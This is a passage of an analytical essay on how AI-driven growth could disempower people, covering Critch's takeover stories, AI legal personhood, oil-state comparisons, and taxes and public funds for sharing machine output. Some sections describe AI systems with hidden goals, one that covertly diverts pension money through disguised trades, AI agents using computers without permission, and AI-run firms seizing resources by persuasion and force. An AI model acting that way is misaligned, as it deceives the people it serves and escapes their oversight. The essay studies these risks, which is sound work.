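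The result depends on small errors getting into new machines and going uncorrected. Engineers can compare a copy of a program with the original bit by bit, which breeders can't do with animals, and they would have 700 generations in which to notice the errors. But a perfect copy is not enough if nobody understands the original, and no one can yet predict everything a trained neural network will do.

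*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, had already argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* replies that people choose which AI systems to keep, much as they bred docile animals, so even a ruthless market might not reward selfishness. It agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Critch's companies would fall between these two cases, because people would still buy their products but would no longer supervise how they were made.

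In his story, supervision fails partly because the companies switch to digital currencies when banks prove too slow, which leaves auditors little to follow. Board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Competition regulators look for harm to consumers, who are enjoying cheap goods. In another version, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax theirs. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

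Governments could stop some of this early, for instance by requiring accounts that people can read, which tax inspectors would want anyway. Intervening would get harder every year, because shutting down the companies would mean giving up the goods they make.

Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which engineers are automated before managers and another in which banks keep up, and they all end the same way. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if different people lead at different times. He therefore thinks that making each AI system safe may not be enough, and that governments and companies also need to reduce the competitive pressure. Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that some risks come from how AI systems and institutions interact, even if no single system behaves badly.

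If the AI systems running the companies did what their owners wanted, competition would squeeze people out very slowly. Suppose two groups of owners start with equal capital. One reinvests 95 percent of its income and lives on the rest, while the other reinvests 99 percent. By the time the second group's capital had grown 10,000-fold, the first group's would still be about 70 percent as large. People could therefore live very well in a fast-growing economy without falling far behind. Critch's story is most worrying if many companies' AI systems have hidden goals at the same time, or if owners stop checking on them.

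### Accounts, contracts and legal standing

In 2026, AI agents could make contracts and payments, but legally they acted for a person or company. Since around 2000, most American states have had laws that let software form a contract without anyone reviewing it, and the contract binds the person or company using the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a service that lets AI agents pay with a customer's card.

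Cryptocurrency is easier for a machine to hold, because anyone or anything with the secret key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, although its creator controlled the wallet. An AI system with its own key could hold money in practice, but it still couldn't go to court if someone stole the money, or register land in its own name.

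Hadfield and Koh compare AI agents to people before states kept records. Rulers of Qin in ancient China imposed surnames so they could tax people, and in Athens only registered citizens could own land or enforce contracts in court. Companies must register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no such registration system, so someone who makes a deal with one may not know who is responsible for it.

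Governments could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. But Hadfield and Koh note that courts rarely hold people liable for what they could not foresee, and an owner can foresee less when the instructions are broad, such as "go make $1 million". AI agents could instead become legal persons, as companies did. Suing them would achieve little unless they had assets that a court could seize. This solution would therefore give machines property, which they could save and reinvest like any other owner.

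Some researchers want to prevent machines from owning resources. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, write that a machine has no legal capacity or tax residence, and they call legal personhood for machines unworkable. They propose a digital passport for every AI agent or robot above a certain size, recording its legal owner, country of operation, output and energy use. The machine would have no rights, and all its earnings would appear in its owner's accounts. No government has tried this design.

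AI systems might not need legal personhood to control resources, because companies already have it. Since 2021, Wyoming has let some companies state in their founding documents that algorithms manage them. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this. More simply, a company's human shareholders could choose never to overrule its AI managers. The shareholders would own the company on paper, while the AI managers decided how to use its land and factories and how much profit to reinvest.

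### Taking without trade

Machines could also get resources without owning or buying them. Korinek's examples are computer viruses, rent extraction by more intelligent machines, and brute force. Criminals already infect other people's computers with programs that mine cryptocurrency, so the victims pay for the electricity and the criminals keep the coins. A program could do the same to support itself. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents used computer systems without permission, including some belonging to outside organisations.

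Deception could be harder to notice. Grey and Segerie define it as a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it outputs, which distinguishes it from a mistake. If an AI system managing a pension fund diverted an extra 1 percent of it every year through trades that looked like ordinary costs, savers would have only half the money they should have had after about 69 years. A more intelligent system could extract rent without lying, by judging the value of a company or a piece of land better than the seller.

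Force is the most direct way for machines to take resources, but it needs the most equipment. People still make up the world's armies and police forces, and a machine that seized a power station would soon need people or other robots to maintain it. In Critch's fastest story, AI-run organisations therefore use money and persuasion before they use weapons. Anonymous news sites leak true information that pushes companies into deals with the organisations, which also give homeowners free cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. Armed drones visit heads of state only later. A factory in that story can build another in about six hours, far faster than anything in the evidence on industrial growth. If factories took longer to build, governments would have more time to respond, but the organisations could still use persuasion.

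### Starting with all the property

The best argument that people would keep most of the gains is that they own everything now. Machines can get only what people sell them, give them or fail to protect. In a post for Econlib (2013), the economist Bryan Caplan imagines software that perfectly replaces human labour and costs nothing to copy. While the software is patented, the patent's owner limits supply to keep the price up, so wages fall but not to zero. Once the patent expires, wages fall to zero and output soars. All of that output goes to the human owners of land, capital and other assets, so the average person is richer. Those who have only their labour to sell starve unless charity or taxes support them.

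One of Caplan's readers calculated that if owners had 1,000 times today's median income and gave 1 percent to charity, each could support ten people at today's standard of living. This assumes that the owners are willing to give and that land and food have not become much more expensive.

Another reader's objection that AI systems would also consume holds only if an AI system can keep what it buys, or if nobody can dismiss it. The reader argued that an AI system that replaced a manager would have to bid for steel and electricity, so part of the economy would consist of AI systems producing for each other. Since people could offer them nothing useful, the machines might then stop producing for people. But a human purchasing manager can spend millions on steel without owning any of it, because the company's shareholders own it and can dismiss the manager.

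Starting with all the property is also less of an advantage in a fast-growing economy. If the stock of machines and buildings grows 100-fold, at least 99 percent of it is new, and today's owners keep their share only if they also own the new stock. Trammell and Patel note that wealth and political power moved from Europe's landowning aristocracy to a new middle class during the Industrial Revolution. The landowners kept their land, but other people built the factories. People who own shares in the companies that build the robot economy would do better than those landowners, but people whose wealth is mostly a house or an old company might not.

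As long as AI systems can't legally own anything, people must ultimately own every factory, usually through companies. This would prevent AI systems from gradually and openly saving enough to own most property, and it would give shareholders the right to replace an AI manager that worked against them. But shareholders would have to notice the manager's conduct in time, and courts and police would have to enforce that right against companies that produced most of the country's income. The rule would also not prevent a few families from owning nearly everything.

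## Whether governments would keep a share for people

People who could no longer earn a living and owned little would depend on what governments chose to give them. Governments have supported their citizens partly because they needed them, and machines could end that need.

### Why states have needed people

States depend on their citizens for taxes, work and military service. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence may protect people more than voting does. A state that wants skilled workers pays for schools, and one that wants a willing army extends political rights to the people who serve in it. Even dictators need people to staff the police. In 2024 about 84 percent of American federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so a government that ruined its workers would lose most of its revenue.

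History partly supports this. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich mainly when they drafted mass armies, and much less in response to inequality or the spread of voting. Soldiers can also refuse orders. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

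With enough automation, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, replace officials with software, and use cameras and drones to stop protests before they grew. Binder adds that a small country with automated factories could have more firepower than a much larger one without them, so rulers would not need a loyal population even in a war. Engineers could design drones to refuse unlawful orders, but the governments buying them would have little reason to ask for this feature.

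People's property and political power could then weaken together. The owners of automated companies would pay most of the taxes and could outspend everyone else on lobbying. Voters might use the state to redistribute the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. This could happen without anyone planning it. Ministers might first ask AI systems which laws to pass and later let them write the laws, while elections went on as usual.

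Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford basic necessities. The first could lead to the second, because people without influence could not stop a later cut in their income. How likely that is depends on how governments behave when they do not need their people's money.

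### Oil states

Some governments already depend on oil revenue. Binder writes that rulers with oil wells can ignore their people and often do, and that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". He offers no evidence for the comparison, but political scientists have studied oil-funded governments for decades.

Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that, among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those relying on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries back as far as 1800 and found no sign that they became less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm began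 around the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the money.

Ross reviewed the research in 2015 and concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is weaker, though Venezuela, which had been a democracy for four decades, is a worrying case.

Losing political power has not always meant losing income. Kuwait charges its citizens no income tax and employs most of those who work. In May 2024 its emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years, but the jobs and benefits continued. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, a 2006 survey found about three-quarters of the population in poverty, even though oil had made the country one of the richest in Africa per person. Without political power, people's living standards depended on what their rulers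 wanted.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and puts the state's oil income into a fund that owns shares worldwide. The fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, more than $350,000 per Norwegian. By convention, the government spends about 3 percent of it a year, which covers roughly a quarter of the budget. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a very large source of income that needs few workers. But most of the budget comes from ordinary taxes, so Norway still needs its people to work.

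A payment that almost everybody receives can shrink even under a democratic government. Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that it had to compete with other spending. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one but worth less than a third as much after inflation.

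The oil comparison is therefore a reasonable warning, but it supports a narrower claim than Binder's. Oil wealth mostly protects rulers who are already unaccountable, so a country's institutions when automation arrives would matter a great deal. Automation could be worse than oil because it could replace the people who guard rulers, whom even the richest oil states still need. But it could also produce far more wealth than any oilfield, so supporting people would take a much smaller share of it.

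### Reasons to expect people to keep a share

People often keep their property after they lose political power. The Grosvenor family acquired about 300 acres of what is now central London through a marriage in 1677, and still owns them although Britain's aristocrats long ago lost control of Parliament. Courts applied the same rules to the family as to everyone else, and other owners had reasons to want equal treatment. Welfare states can be just as durable. Germany's public pension system dates from 1889 and has survived two world wars, a dictatorship and the division of the country.

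But some owners who couldn't defend their property by force have lost it. Between 1536 and 1541 Henry VIII took the land of England's monasteries, perhaps a fifth of the country's farmland, and the monks could do little to stop him. The German pension system, meanwhile, has always served a state that needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that every state in history has needed people.

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep receiving support without being useful. Rich countries spend around 8 percent of their output on public pensions, though most pensioners neither work nor fight. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and their votes count as much as anyone else's. But they paid in while they worked, and younger people expect to need pensions themselves. The owners of an automated economy might never expect to need support.

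Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks AI may lead to new kinds of taxation, as earlier economic shifts did. Governments created welfare states in the late 19th century, modern income taxes in the early 20th and value added taxes (taxes on consumption) later. He notes that governments sometimes responded late. Britain, for example, paid its first state pensions in 1909, more than a century after its Industrial Revolution began. A machine economy that doubled every year or two would give governments less time to respond.

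People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out protest, political movements and changes of mind, which have redirected earlier technologies. He expects a major social upheaval as people come to believe that very advanced AI is on its way, perhaps before it arrives. I find this argument convincing for the early years, when strikes would still stop factories and soldiers would still be human, but weaker later on. Cotra guesses that a few thousand workers might be enough to keep a nearly automated economy running, so most people could lose this leverage well before machines became self-sufficient.

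### What support would cost

If a government gave people a fixed amount of goods and services, worth 20 percent of today's output, growth would make that support a much smaller share of output.

| Output doubles every | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Share needed for the same support |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3 percent a year) | 1.3 | 15% |
| 5 years | 4 | 5% |
| 2 years | 32 | 0.6% |
| 1.2 years | 320 | 0.06% |

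In the third row, output doubles five times, so an amount equal to 20 percent of the original output is only about 0.6 percent of the final output. Korinek writes that compensating workers would take only "a small sliver" of the growing output, although politics might prevent it.

The first few years would be the hardest. Binder's economy could take more than four years to double for the first time, and supporting people would still use 10 percent of output during that time. Tax revenue from wages could also fall in those years.

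If people needed land, the cost of supporting them would also stop falling as a share of output. In the worked example with 100,000 plots, food for 100 people costs about 163 a day before the machines arrive, or 20 percent of output. Once the machines have multiplied, it costs 438, or 3 percent of the larger output. Growing the food takes a tenth of the land, and landowners receive 30 percent of output, so the share cannot fall below 3 percent however much output grows. Any government that wanted to pay this could afford it.

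### Incomes, reserves and steering

Korinek's 2018 slides list three policies for a long-run race between people and machines over scarce resources, including a regular subsistence income for everybody. Its weakness is that the amount would have to keep up with the price of necessities. In the worked example, the price of a day's food rises from 1.63 to 20.18 as machines become more efficient, so an income fixed in money would soon leave people hungry. Governments would have to keep raising the income for people who could offer them nothing in return.

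Another is what he calls a "human reservation", which gives people restricted property rights over some resources. Owners might, for example, be allowed to farm or rent out their land, but not to sell it to machines. This would keep people from selling their land cheaply and then having nothing to live on. It would also set the economy back only slightly. If reserving a tenth of the land cut output by a tenth, an economy that doubled every two years would make up the loss in less than four months.

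Land reserved for people would stay theirs only as long as the stronger side respected the arrangement. In 1887 the US Congress began dividing tribal land into individual plots and selling much of the rest to settlers, and Native Americans' land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. People would also need a limit on total energy use, because if machines used enough energy to warm the Earth by 8°C, reserved farms would fail along with all the others.

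Korinek's remaining policy is to steer technology, which could mean favouring machines that make human work more valuable. US taxes currently give companies the opposite incentive. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the tax system takes more than 25 percent of the return to labour, but only about 5 percent of the return to equipment and software since the 2017 tax reform. Governments could remove this bias without predicting how technology will develop. Choosing which inventions to favour is much harder, because a tool that helps workers today may replace them after its next update.

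### Taxing wages, spending, land and machines

Whatever governments promised people, they would need something to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of output:

*s*/(1 + ε*s*)

Here *s* is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, and at most 5 percent when the labour share is 5 percent. American governments now collect about 25 percent of output in taxes. With the same ε, no tax on wages could raise that much if the labour share were below about 29 percent.

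Korinek and Lockwood would then rely on taxing consumption. Replacing all existing American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. Because owners would pay only when they spent their profits, the tax would not discourage investment, but it would raise little from owners who kept reinvesting. If consumption fell from two-thirds of output to one-third, raising the same share of output would require a rate of 75 percent, though a government could need a smaller share if the economy grew fast.

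Taxes on AI services fit this approach if customers pay them only on final use. A household's chatbot subscription would be taxable, but a factory's use of the same AI system would not. Once AI systems used much of the output for purposes of their own, a tax on human consumption would miss that output. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the machines' capital, much as a fishery takes part of the stock each year and leaves the rest to breed. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4 percent. If machines and buildings were worth three years of output, a 4 percent tax would raise 12 percent of output a year.

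A tax on robots would be harder to run. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites doubts about whether anyone could define, administer or justify one. A self-steering tractor might count as a robot, and so might a dishwasher. Syed and colleagues object that a flat charge would treat a machine that replaces a worker the same as one that makes the worker safer. There can still be a case for taxing AI earlier. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes the best policy when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

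Land seems to me the best thing to tax, because nobody can hide it or move it abroad, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. In the worked example, a tax of 11 percent on landowners' rent would pay for everybody's food. Korinek and Lockwood say that governments tax such rents much less than economic theory recommends. Assessors have to separate the value of a site from the value of the building on it, and politicians risk losing homeowners' votes. A land tax would also raise little extra money in the early years, before machines had made land scarce.

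### Public funds and limits on ownership

A public fund would give people a share of the machines' profits. If a fund owned 5 percent of all companies, profits were 60 percent of output and companies paid out half their profits, the fund would receive 1.5 percent of output. After a 32-fold increase in output, that share would be worth 48 percent of today's output, more than twice the 20 percent in the earlier calculation.

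It would get that much only if it also owned 5 percent of the new companies. Under a proposal by Syed and colleagues, companies that received large public research grants, contracts or computing would give the fund 1 to 5 percent of their shares. A company that needed no public help could avoid this. The fund would pay citizens a dividend and support workers who lost their jobs. Politicians could later spend the dividend money on something else, as they have in Alaska, and a government that depended on AI profits might be reluctant to regulate AI companies.

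Korinek and Lockwood suggest creating funds early, as insurance. They also discuss windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share exceptionally large profits. A company can later abandon such a promise. OpenAI, for example, used to cap its investors' returns and reserve anything above the cap for its non-profit parent, but in 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 percent instead.

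Kulveit and colleagues also propose restricting which assets AI systems may own and which decisions they may make without people. They expect such limits to work only for a time, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by getting around it.

### What governments have done so far

No government is known to have enacted a tax or public fund designed to replace wages lost to AI. In 2017 the European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax. That year South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that bought automated equipment, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax in the United States in October 2025. That July, Congress had expanded tax breaks for buying equipment by permanently allowing companies to deduct the full cost at once, including for robots and servers.

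Some measures spread ownership a little. The same American law gives each child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000 invested in shares, but adults get no such deposit. If the shares grew as fast as an economy that doubled every two years, the account would be worth $32,000 after ten years. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, but citizens receive no dividend from it. In December 2025 South Korea launched a fund of 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) to invest in AI, chips and other industries, with a small part open to ordinary savers.

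Limits on what AI systems can own are also at an early stage. Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

### Competition between states

A government that supports its people spends resources that a rival could put into more factories. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Shulman argues that a country that holds back could end up facing rivals with economies 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as large. Like Binder, he expects the industry to move to places with loose rules. He thinks the United Arab Emirates, for example, would allow the construction if it could become 100 times richer.

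How far a country falls behind others depends on how it supports its people. Suppose several countries each produce 100 a year, and a country that reinvests everything doubles its output every two years. The support in this table uses output that a country would otherwise reinvest.

| Policy | Output after ten years | Support for people that year |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvest everything | 3,200 | 0 |
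| Give people a fixed 20 a year | 2,580 | 20 |
| Give people 20 percent of output every year | 1,600 | 320 |
| Do not automate, and grow 3 percent a year | 134 | – |

The country that gives its people a fixed amount falls about eight months behind and then stays there. Competition therefore gives governments a strong reason to automate, but only a weak reason not to keep everyone fed and housed. Sharing the growth sets a country back more, since the third country's economy ends up half as large as the first's. A government that feared an attack might not accept that, and companies might move to places with lower taxes.

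Agreements between governments could reduce this pressure. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on profits, and dozens later made this law. A similar minimum could apply to profits from automated industry. But the United States never adopted the tax rules, and in January 2026 the other countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from important parts of the rules. A minimum tax on machines would probably need the support of the countries that have the most machines, and those countries would gain least from it.

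Governments could also agree to limit how fast machine industry grows or how much land and energy it uses. These limits would be easier to check than limits on software, because satellites can detect mines, power stations and waste heat. The 1991 protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans mining on an entire continent, but nobody was making money from mining there. Countries would have far more reason to break a limit on a machine industry that doubled every two years.

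People in countries without much machine industry would be in the weakest position, since they could not vote in the countries that had it. Korinek notes that no established institutions redistribute income between countries on a large scale. Rich countries gave 0.33 percent of their income as foreign aid in 2024. If they gave the same share of an income 32 times as large, the aid would come to about $1,000 a year for each person in the rest of the world, a little less than the World Bank's extreme poverty line. Several rich countries, including the United States, cut their aid in 2025.
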